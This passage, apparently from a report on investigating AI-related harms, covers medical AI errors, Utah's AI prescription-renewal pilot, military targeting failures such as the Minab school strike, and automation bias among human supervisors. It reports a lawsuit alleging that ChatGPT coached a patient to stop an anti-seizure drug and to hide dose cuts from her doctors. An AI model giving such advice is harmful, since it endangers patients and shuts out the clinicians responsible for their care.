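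Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians. Each wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If a plan omits a test, the chat transcript can therefore change the inquiry by showing whether the software failed to mention the test or the doctor read about it and did not order it.

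### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah in which its AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including apixaban. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

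Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription with AI. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a network that supplies records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over. Otherwise, the software asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to a physician.

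These checks could all miss the error in the apixaban case. The bottle and Surescripts would both show 5 mg, and the agreement's list of questions does not mention weight. The state office concedes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a dispensing record does not reliably include creatinine results, new kidney disease or a dose change from a recent doctor's visit. It also concedes that such information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

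The office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical record or have a free telehealth appointment. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with little information, and that failure to take medication is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. These are good reasons not to compare the software with an ideal doctor. The office's other argument, that full records would add little safety because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, is less convincing. The same memo proposed laboratory tests for two drugs on the list, apixaban and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone.

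The memo proposed that patients taking apixaban answer questions about bleeding before every refill, receive a first supply of only 30 days, and see a physician at about 90 days to check their kidneys and whether they still needed the drug. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

Physicians checked every decision in the first phase. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31 per cent of the referrals were overcautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed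 the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two physicians approved 97 per cent.

The second review could only raise the approval rate, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal using the information the software had gathered. If the software had not asked the woman about her weight, a physician might well have approved 5 mg of apixaban, and the results would have counted this error as agreement.

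About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page of updates, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is mildly reassuring, but a hospital that treats a bleeding ulcer caused by a drug may not know that AI renewed the prescription, so the case could go unreported.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That was still true after seven months, but the agreement reduces physician review in stages. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5 to 10 per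 cent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second phase as a check of 10 per cent of cases. In either version, a wrong dose could reach a patient before a physician saw it.

The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point, which would greatly help investigators. But it exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to give patients their medical records. It also shields doctors from some disciplinary action when their only role in a renewal is to be named as the prescriber, so the doctor named on a bottle may know nothing about the case. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The memo asked the company to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides, lists updated terms among the pilot's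 improvements.

Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death

Bowen Wan, a Seattle software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 at 31. That October, her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking lamotrigine, which prevents seizures, and that she reduced her dose from 400 mg a day to zero (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026)). They argue that the chatbot effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule for reducing her dose (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They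 also say it advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). No court has tested these claims.

*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in Chinese. In one exchange, apparently about an antidepressant, she asked whether they could cut the pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT reportedly replied "yes, you can absolutely do that" and called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard the term.

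The chat history could show what ChatGPT wrote, although lawyers may argue over the translation. At 1,500 messages a week, a year's history would contain about 78,000 messages, so a few quotations could make ChatGPT's advice look better or worse than it was. An investigator would need to read the whole discussion of lamotrigine, including any warnings.

Wan had begun having seizures almost daily around 2021, while she was still on medication, so the court will also need evidence that the advice to stop lamotrigine caused her death. Refill dates, leftover tablets and any post-mortem measurement of lamotrigine in her blood could show whether she followed the schedule.

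There is some evidence that chatbots give patients unsafe advice fairly often. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to chatbots and found 5 to 13 per cent of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. But the study tested older models, including GPT-4o, so its figures may not apply to current ones.

### Why asking again may not reproduce the error

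Investigators can repeat the question that produced a wrong dose, but a correct answer does not rule out a fault in the software. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 3 per cent of its answers to a particular question. If an investigator asks the question 20 times, there is a 54 per cent chance that all 20 answers will be safe (0.97^20). If the investigator asks it 100 times, the chance of missing the fault is still about 5 per cent.

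Repeating a test helps only if the model is still the same. Companies can update a model without changing the product's name, and a test of the new version shows little about what the old one did. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when one company said its product was being updated and asked them to test it again. They published both results.

The exact prompt matters just as much. Suppose the woman's doctor had asked a chatbot about apixaban. If the doctor gave her weight as 57 kg and the chatbot ignored it, the chatbot made the error. If the doctor left the weight out, the doctor shares the blame, although a good chatbot should have asked for it. Investigators cannot tell these cases apart without the prompt. A prompt reconstructed from memory is a poor substitute, because every model in the NOHARM tests did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected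 the advice. In a long conversation, earlier messages can also affect the answer, so investigators need those too.

A hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by saving the full prompt, the answer and the version number with the patient's record, and by requiring the supplier to keep old versions available for testing. When a patient uses a chatbot at home, only the company can take most of these steps.

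### What a clinician should be able to review

A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore from FDA device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

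According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. National Law Review adds data quality and known limitations to this list. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says the software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and state what is unknown.

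For the woman on apixaban, the facts about her own case matter most. The note "weight 66 kg, recorded 14 months ago" might have helped her doctor, but a general account of how the developer validated the program would not have.

In January 2026, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA also said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, the software had to offer a list. A doctor who sees a single option has nothing to compare it with, so the facts behind it matter more. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that software for time-critical decisions may fail the review condition, but that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". The guidance also does not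 address software that advises patients, so it does not help with a case like Wan's.

### A model incident file

The following file covers the apixaban case, with invented findings. It keeps facts about the dose separate from conclusions about the injury.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Harm | Hospital admission on 24 March with a bleeding stomach ulcer |
| Dose | Took 5 mg twice a day from 3 March; the label called for 2.5 mg. A hospital pharmacist confirmed this |
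| Inputs used | Age 81, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, weight 66 kg from 14 months earlier |
| Correct inputs | Same age and creatinine. Weight 57 kg on admission and 58 kg at a physiotherapy clinic in February, in a record the program could not read |
| Prompt and output | Full text of both, including the supplier's standing instructions. The output said to continue 5 mg and did not mention the age of the weight |
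| Software | Model version, settings, drug reference and date of the last update; the supplier has kept a working copy |
| Clinician | The screen showed the weight without a date. The doctor signed after 11 seconds and recorded no other check |
| Pharmacist | The pharmacy system held no weight and gave no alert |
| Patient | 42 tablets gone after 21 days, which matches the label. She had also taken ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding |
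| Reruns | With 66 kg: 5 mg in 50 of 50 runs. With 57 kg: 2.5 mg in 48 runs and 5 mg in 2 |
| Cause of the wrong dose | The outdated weight. The undated display and the pharmacy's missing weight made it harder to catch |
| Not established | Whether 2.5 mg would have prevented the bleeding, given the ibuprofen |
| Others at risk | 31 patients over 80 who take 5 mg and have no weight from the past six months; the clinic is calling them in |

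The February weight is in the file because a weight taken on 24 March does not establish what she weighed on 3 March. The two wrong answers with the correct weight did not cause this incident, but they need a separate investigation because they point to a second fault that would remain even if the clinic weighed every patient.

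## Investigating weapons that hit the wrong target

After a strike on the wrong target, the armed force that fired usually holds the evidence, runs the inquiry and decides how much to publish. The site may also be in enemy territory. Outsiders have to rely on satellite images, missile fragments, witnesses and officials who talk to reporters. Most of what is known about the worst recent case comes from these sources.

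### Weapons that fire by themselves and software that proposes targets

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some air-defence systems have been able to do this for decades, because the crew may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. If one hits the wrong target, investigators examine its sensors, its rules for classifying objects and the mode the crew had chosen. Philosophers who write about the responsibility gap often have such weapons in mind.

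Other software only proposes targets or gathers information about them, and a person approves each strike. A separate weapon, which may contain no AI, then flies to the coordinates. The weapon may hit exactly where its crew aimed it even if the target is wrong, so investigators need to know where the coordinates came from, what the software displayed and how carefully anyone checked.

In the cases below, the Patriot missile system and the Oerlikon gun followed rules that engineers had written by hand, rather than using models that had learned from examples. The Maven Smart System, which the US military used in Iran, does include learned models, but much of the reported failure there concerns an ordinary database.

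### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in May 2004.

The board found that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The battery sent a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.

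The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

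On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. According to a 2018 book on autonomous weapons by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without intending to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. The people involved apparently did not realise that their order would lead to a launch, whereas in the Tornado case people had accepted the computer's classification.

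The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in January 2005. The board criticised the identification equipment, which had already performed badly in exercises, and the largely automatic operating procedure. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very low error rate can produce mistakes, as it can when a face recognition system searches a large gallery.

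Engineers had written the criteria by hand, so the board did not need an explanation method to find out why the computer had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, and it could say which criteria to tighten. On the night, the crew's screen showed a missile symbol but not how loosely the system defined a missile.

### The Oerlikon gun in South Africa

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun went out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. A computer could aim the gun, and people still mention the accident in discussions of "killer robots".

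The cause is disputed. An army spokesman, Brigadier General Kwena Mangope, said soon afterwards that the computerised gun seemed to have jammed before some sort of explosion, and had then fired uncontrollably. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence guns, doubted that the fault was purely mechanical, and said he had seen one of these guns swing out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. In early 2008 the defence ministry said its board of inquiry had found that the failure was mechanical. A pin had sheared in the part that switches the gun between hand and motor control.

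If the board was right, the gun did not select anyone as a target, and better target-recognition software would not have saved the nine soldiers. Young's memory of earlier trials is a reason to examine the control system, but it does not show what happened at Lohatlha. A record of the computer's commands to the motors would be much stronger evidence. If the gun turned without a command, the fault was probably mechanical or electrical. If the computer sent a command, investigators should examine the software and its inputs. Engineers could also fit a broken pin to an identical, unloaded gun and see whether it moved the same way.

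### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The account below is based on satellite images and on what current and former officials told reporters, mostly anonymously.

The school building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and a fence between the school and the base in 2016. An analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

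An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Called MIDB, it dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late.

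Officials might still have caught the old record just before the war. The New Arab reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-verify outdated intelligence, and officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder notes that Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but that it is unclear whether anyone started this procedure for the school.

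Former military officials describe the usual checks in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The base was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States had built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers confirm that each target is still legitimate. If something looks odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who saw only outdated information would have had little reason to ask.

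Central Command planned the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program and can suggest targets and weapons. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Reports differ on what its language model contributed. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

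American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A hypothetical 20 teams working nonstop for the previous 48 hours would have had about 58 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The military had studied many of the sites years before, but the final check still had to be quick unless many people took part. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small".

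Officials say that people made the decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as ABC 17 News reported. The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision on Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is probably true, but it leaves open whether the person who approved the strike saw how old the record was or had time to question it.

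### Whether people or AI were to blame

The first detailed reports suggested that AI was probably not at fault for the strike on the Iranian school. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school.

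In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon inquiry. They cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

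These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People let the database go out of date long before the war, and trust in Maven may help to explain why nobody caught the mistake in 2026. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry and spoke six months later, so their account of the final checks deserves more weight. That account is still second-hand, though, and a military under criticism may find it convenient to put some of the blame on a contractor's software. Albergotti's point about what AI could have noticed is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it does not show that anyone had set Maven up to do this.

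Some contradictions remain. Each could be settled by a record that the military or Palantir should hold, if they kept it.

| Open question | What the public accounts suggest | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what proposed the site? | Albergotti's sources point to an old target list; EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended it | The history of the target's entry, and Maven's log of recommendations |
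| Did software warn that the record was old? | CNN's sources describe ignored warnings; Bloomberg's say some staff wrongly expected Maven to flag such problems | Every alert, the screen it appeared on, and who dismissed it |
| Did anyone vet the intelligence? | Unclear | The vetting request, the images the reviewer opened, and the time spent |
| What did the approving officer know? | Hegseth and Petraeus say only that humans decide | The target file as displayed, and the times of opening and approval |

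To fix the system, investigators most need to know whether users saw the warnings. If users saw them and dismissed them, adding more may do little good, especially if hundreds of other targets also carry warnings. If the warnings appeared in one program while staff relied on another, connecting the two programs could help a great deal.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing military tasks can make such errors faster. There were also fewer people to challenge those assumptions. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian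 Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) groups Minab with two earlier American strikes: one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one on misidentified people in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

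### The death toll and the unpublished inquiry

Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165, while Gizmodo reported at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg reported at least 123 children, close to O'Connor's 120. Identifying the dead took months, which may explain some of the differences.

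The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, and that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Recklessness depends on what people knew, so the reported warnings about old intelligence are more directly relevant to that finding than how Maven's models work.

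The American inquiry has been slow to produce public findings. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that the delay since then came from failures that went back years and needed further examination. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them.

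The British board's findings on the Tornado took 14 months to appear, so nine months is not unusually long for such an inquiry. But Britain and the United States acknowledged within hours that a Patriot had probably shot that aircraft down. In the Minab case, officials said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to 凤凰网, but the government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

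### Changes to targeting since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

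These changes address the reported failure fairly directly, because a program that searched public sources could well have found a school with its own website. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst corrects a target's label in Maven and nobody corrects the database, the old label could reappear in the next plan or in another program. Staff also reportedly ignored the old flags, so the military would have to show that they act on the new ones.

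### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous overall. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, tried to answer that question with figures from Somalia. The military had introduced an early version of Maven there in December 2017, which used computer vision to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. The analysis appeared in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published with The Intercept.

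Airwars had collected local reports of strikes attributed to US forces. It compared the number from the two years before Maven's arrival with the number from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
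| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

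The study cannot show that Maven caused either change. The military has not disclosed which strikes used it, so Airwars had to compare periods rather than strikes with and without AI. Other things changed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes in parts of Somalia would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders also became able to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors, according to Bot Mutiny.

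The looser rules began about nine months before Maven arrived, so Airwars could count those months separately in its existing data to see whether civilian harm had already started to rise. Clearly separating Maven's effect from that of the rules would still require the list of strikes that used Maven. The study is better evidence against the claim that AI had made strikes safer, because those who make that claim have produced no figures from Somalia to support it. It also suggests that faster targeting can kill more civilians even if each strike is no less accurate, because there are more strikes.

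Maven's first image-recognition models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Bot Mutiny cites. Air Force Times reports accuracy of about 60 per cent in 2024 data, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Neither figure does much to explain what happened at Minab, where the reported problem was an old description of a building that was easy to see.

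### What US policy requires on traceability

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, new tests after significant changes, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks, such as Patriot batteries, can be exempt from that review.

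On traceability, the directive requires that the relevant personnel be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and data sources. It also refers to the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which call for auditable methods and documentation. These requirements are sensible, but they concern people inside the military and give victims, courts and the public no right to see the records. The directive also does not list what an event log must contain.

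The directive also fits Minab poorly, because a person chose the Tomahawk's target, and Maven proposes or organises targets but doesn't fire weapons. The 2020 principles are broad enough to cover Maven, but the directive's detailed rules are for weapons. ABC 17 News reports that US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but otherwise sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in targeting. In November 2026, countries at a UN conference were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty might leave the same gap, because the UN definition, according to Bot Mutiny, requires a single system to both select and strike a target, which would exclude Maven.

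A rule for such software would need to make the military save the evidence in the table of open questions above, including what each reviewer saw, the date of every source, and each alert and the response to it. Without these records, even an investigator with full security clearance might be unable to tell whether a reviewer ignored a warning or the software never showed one.

### How secrecy limits outside judgement

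Armed forces have good reasons to keep some facts secret. An enemy who knew exactly how a Patriot classifies aircraft could try to fly a bomber so that it met none of the criteria for a threat. Files on a target may also reveal an informant or the quality of a satellite's cameras. But secrecy can hide mistakes from the people who might correct them, and information can stay secret long after releasing it has stopped being dangerous.

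In October 2019, US forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. The AI system Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, as Shabibi reports. Maven may well have detected the vehicle correctly. The important question was why the commander judged it to be a threat, but until Maven's role became public, nobody outside could ask how an AI detection had influenced that judgement.

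In 2025, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Other countries' forces now operate there too, which makes it harder to tell whose strike caused a death. Airwars added a category for unknown international forces in 2024, according to its page *US Forces in Somalia*. Anyone who repeated the 2017 comparison for a newer version of Maven would therefore have worse data.

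Congress also depends on the Pentagon for information. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Four months later, lawmakers were still asking for the inquiry's findings. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB, which is independent of Uber, could obtain the company's data and publish what it found. The military, however, is investigating its own strike on Minab, and the UN mission cannot force it to hand over logs.

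The Pentagon could publish a useful account without exposing its sensors or sources. It could give the age of the target record, the number of warnings and who was responsible for answering them, the time reviewers spent on the target, and whether the database now shows a school. The British report on the Tornado similarly disclosed that the classification criteria were too broad, but did not print them.

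## Judging whether a human supervisor could have prevented the harm

In most of the failures described so far, someone could in theory have stopped the harm. This person might have been the driver, the detective who applied for a warrant, the doctor who signed a prescription or the officer who approved a target. Companies and governments often present that person as the main safeguard. After an accident, investigators have to find out whether he or she could have prevented the harm in practice.

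### Five questions about the supervisor

A supervisor can prevent harm only if they have enough information, time, skill and authority, and a better option than accepting the machine's output.

| Question | What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Did anything the person could see or hear show that the output was wrong? | A replay of the screen, alerts, the case file |
| Time | How long was it from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when acting would have helped? | Event log, video, workload that day |
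| Skill | Could the person recognise this kind of error and correct it? | Training records, recent practice |
| Authority | Could the person overrule the system without asking permission or risking punishment? | Written rules, and what happened to people who did overrule it |
| Alternative | Was a safer action available? | Equipment, staffing, backup procedures |

Investigators should judge whether the supervisor could have prevented the harm from the supervisor's position at the time, which is hard once they know the outcome. Testing several people with similar training can help, if they get the same screen and the same number of seconds and aren't told the outcome. If most of them make the same mistake, a different supervisor would probably not have prevented the harm.

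If the supervisor lacked the time or information to prevent the harm, investigators also need to ask who caused that. A hospital that expects a pharmacist to approve 400 computer-generated prescriptions an hour leaves nine seconds for each, so the hospital caused the shortage of time. A pharmacist who had ten minutes to check a prescription but spent them watching a film did have time. The officer who approved the Minab target may not have seen the age of the record or any reason to ask about it, which would suggest that the fault lay with whoever designed the review.

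### Why supervisors miss errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from the machine.

Errors of commission can be very common, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the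 figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. The study shows that failing to notice a wrong suggestion is weak evidence of unusual carelessness. It does not show how many cancers radiologists miss in practice, because real products should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI.

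Loss of vigilance is a related problem. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 a day will meet an error about once a month, and will learn to expect none the rest of the time. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people comparing pairs of faces missed 25 per cent of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. Kahn and colleagues cite a similar finding that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate automated system than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a system can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching errors, although the system may still cause less harm overall.

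### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can similarly absorb the blame for a machine's failure that they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to conclude that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they lacked the information to understand it, and managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for weeks.

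The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information but could make little sense of it. In 2009, ice blocked the jet's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and restarted whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The two junior pilots had mostly flown highly automated Airbuses and had little practice flying by hand. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

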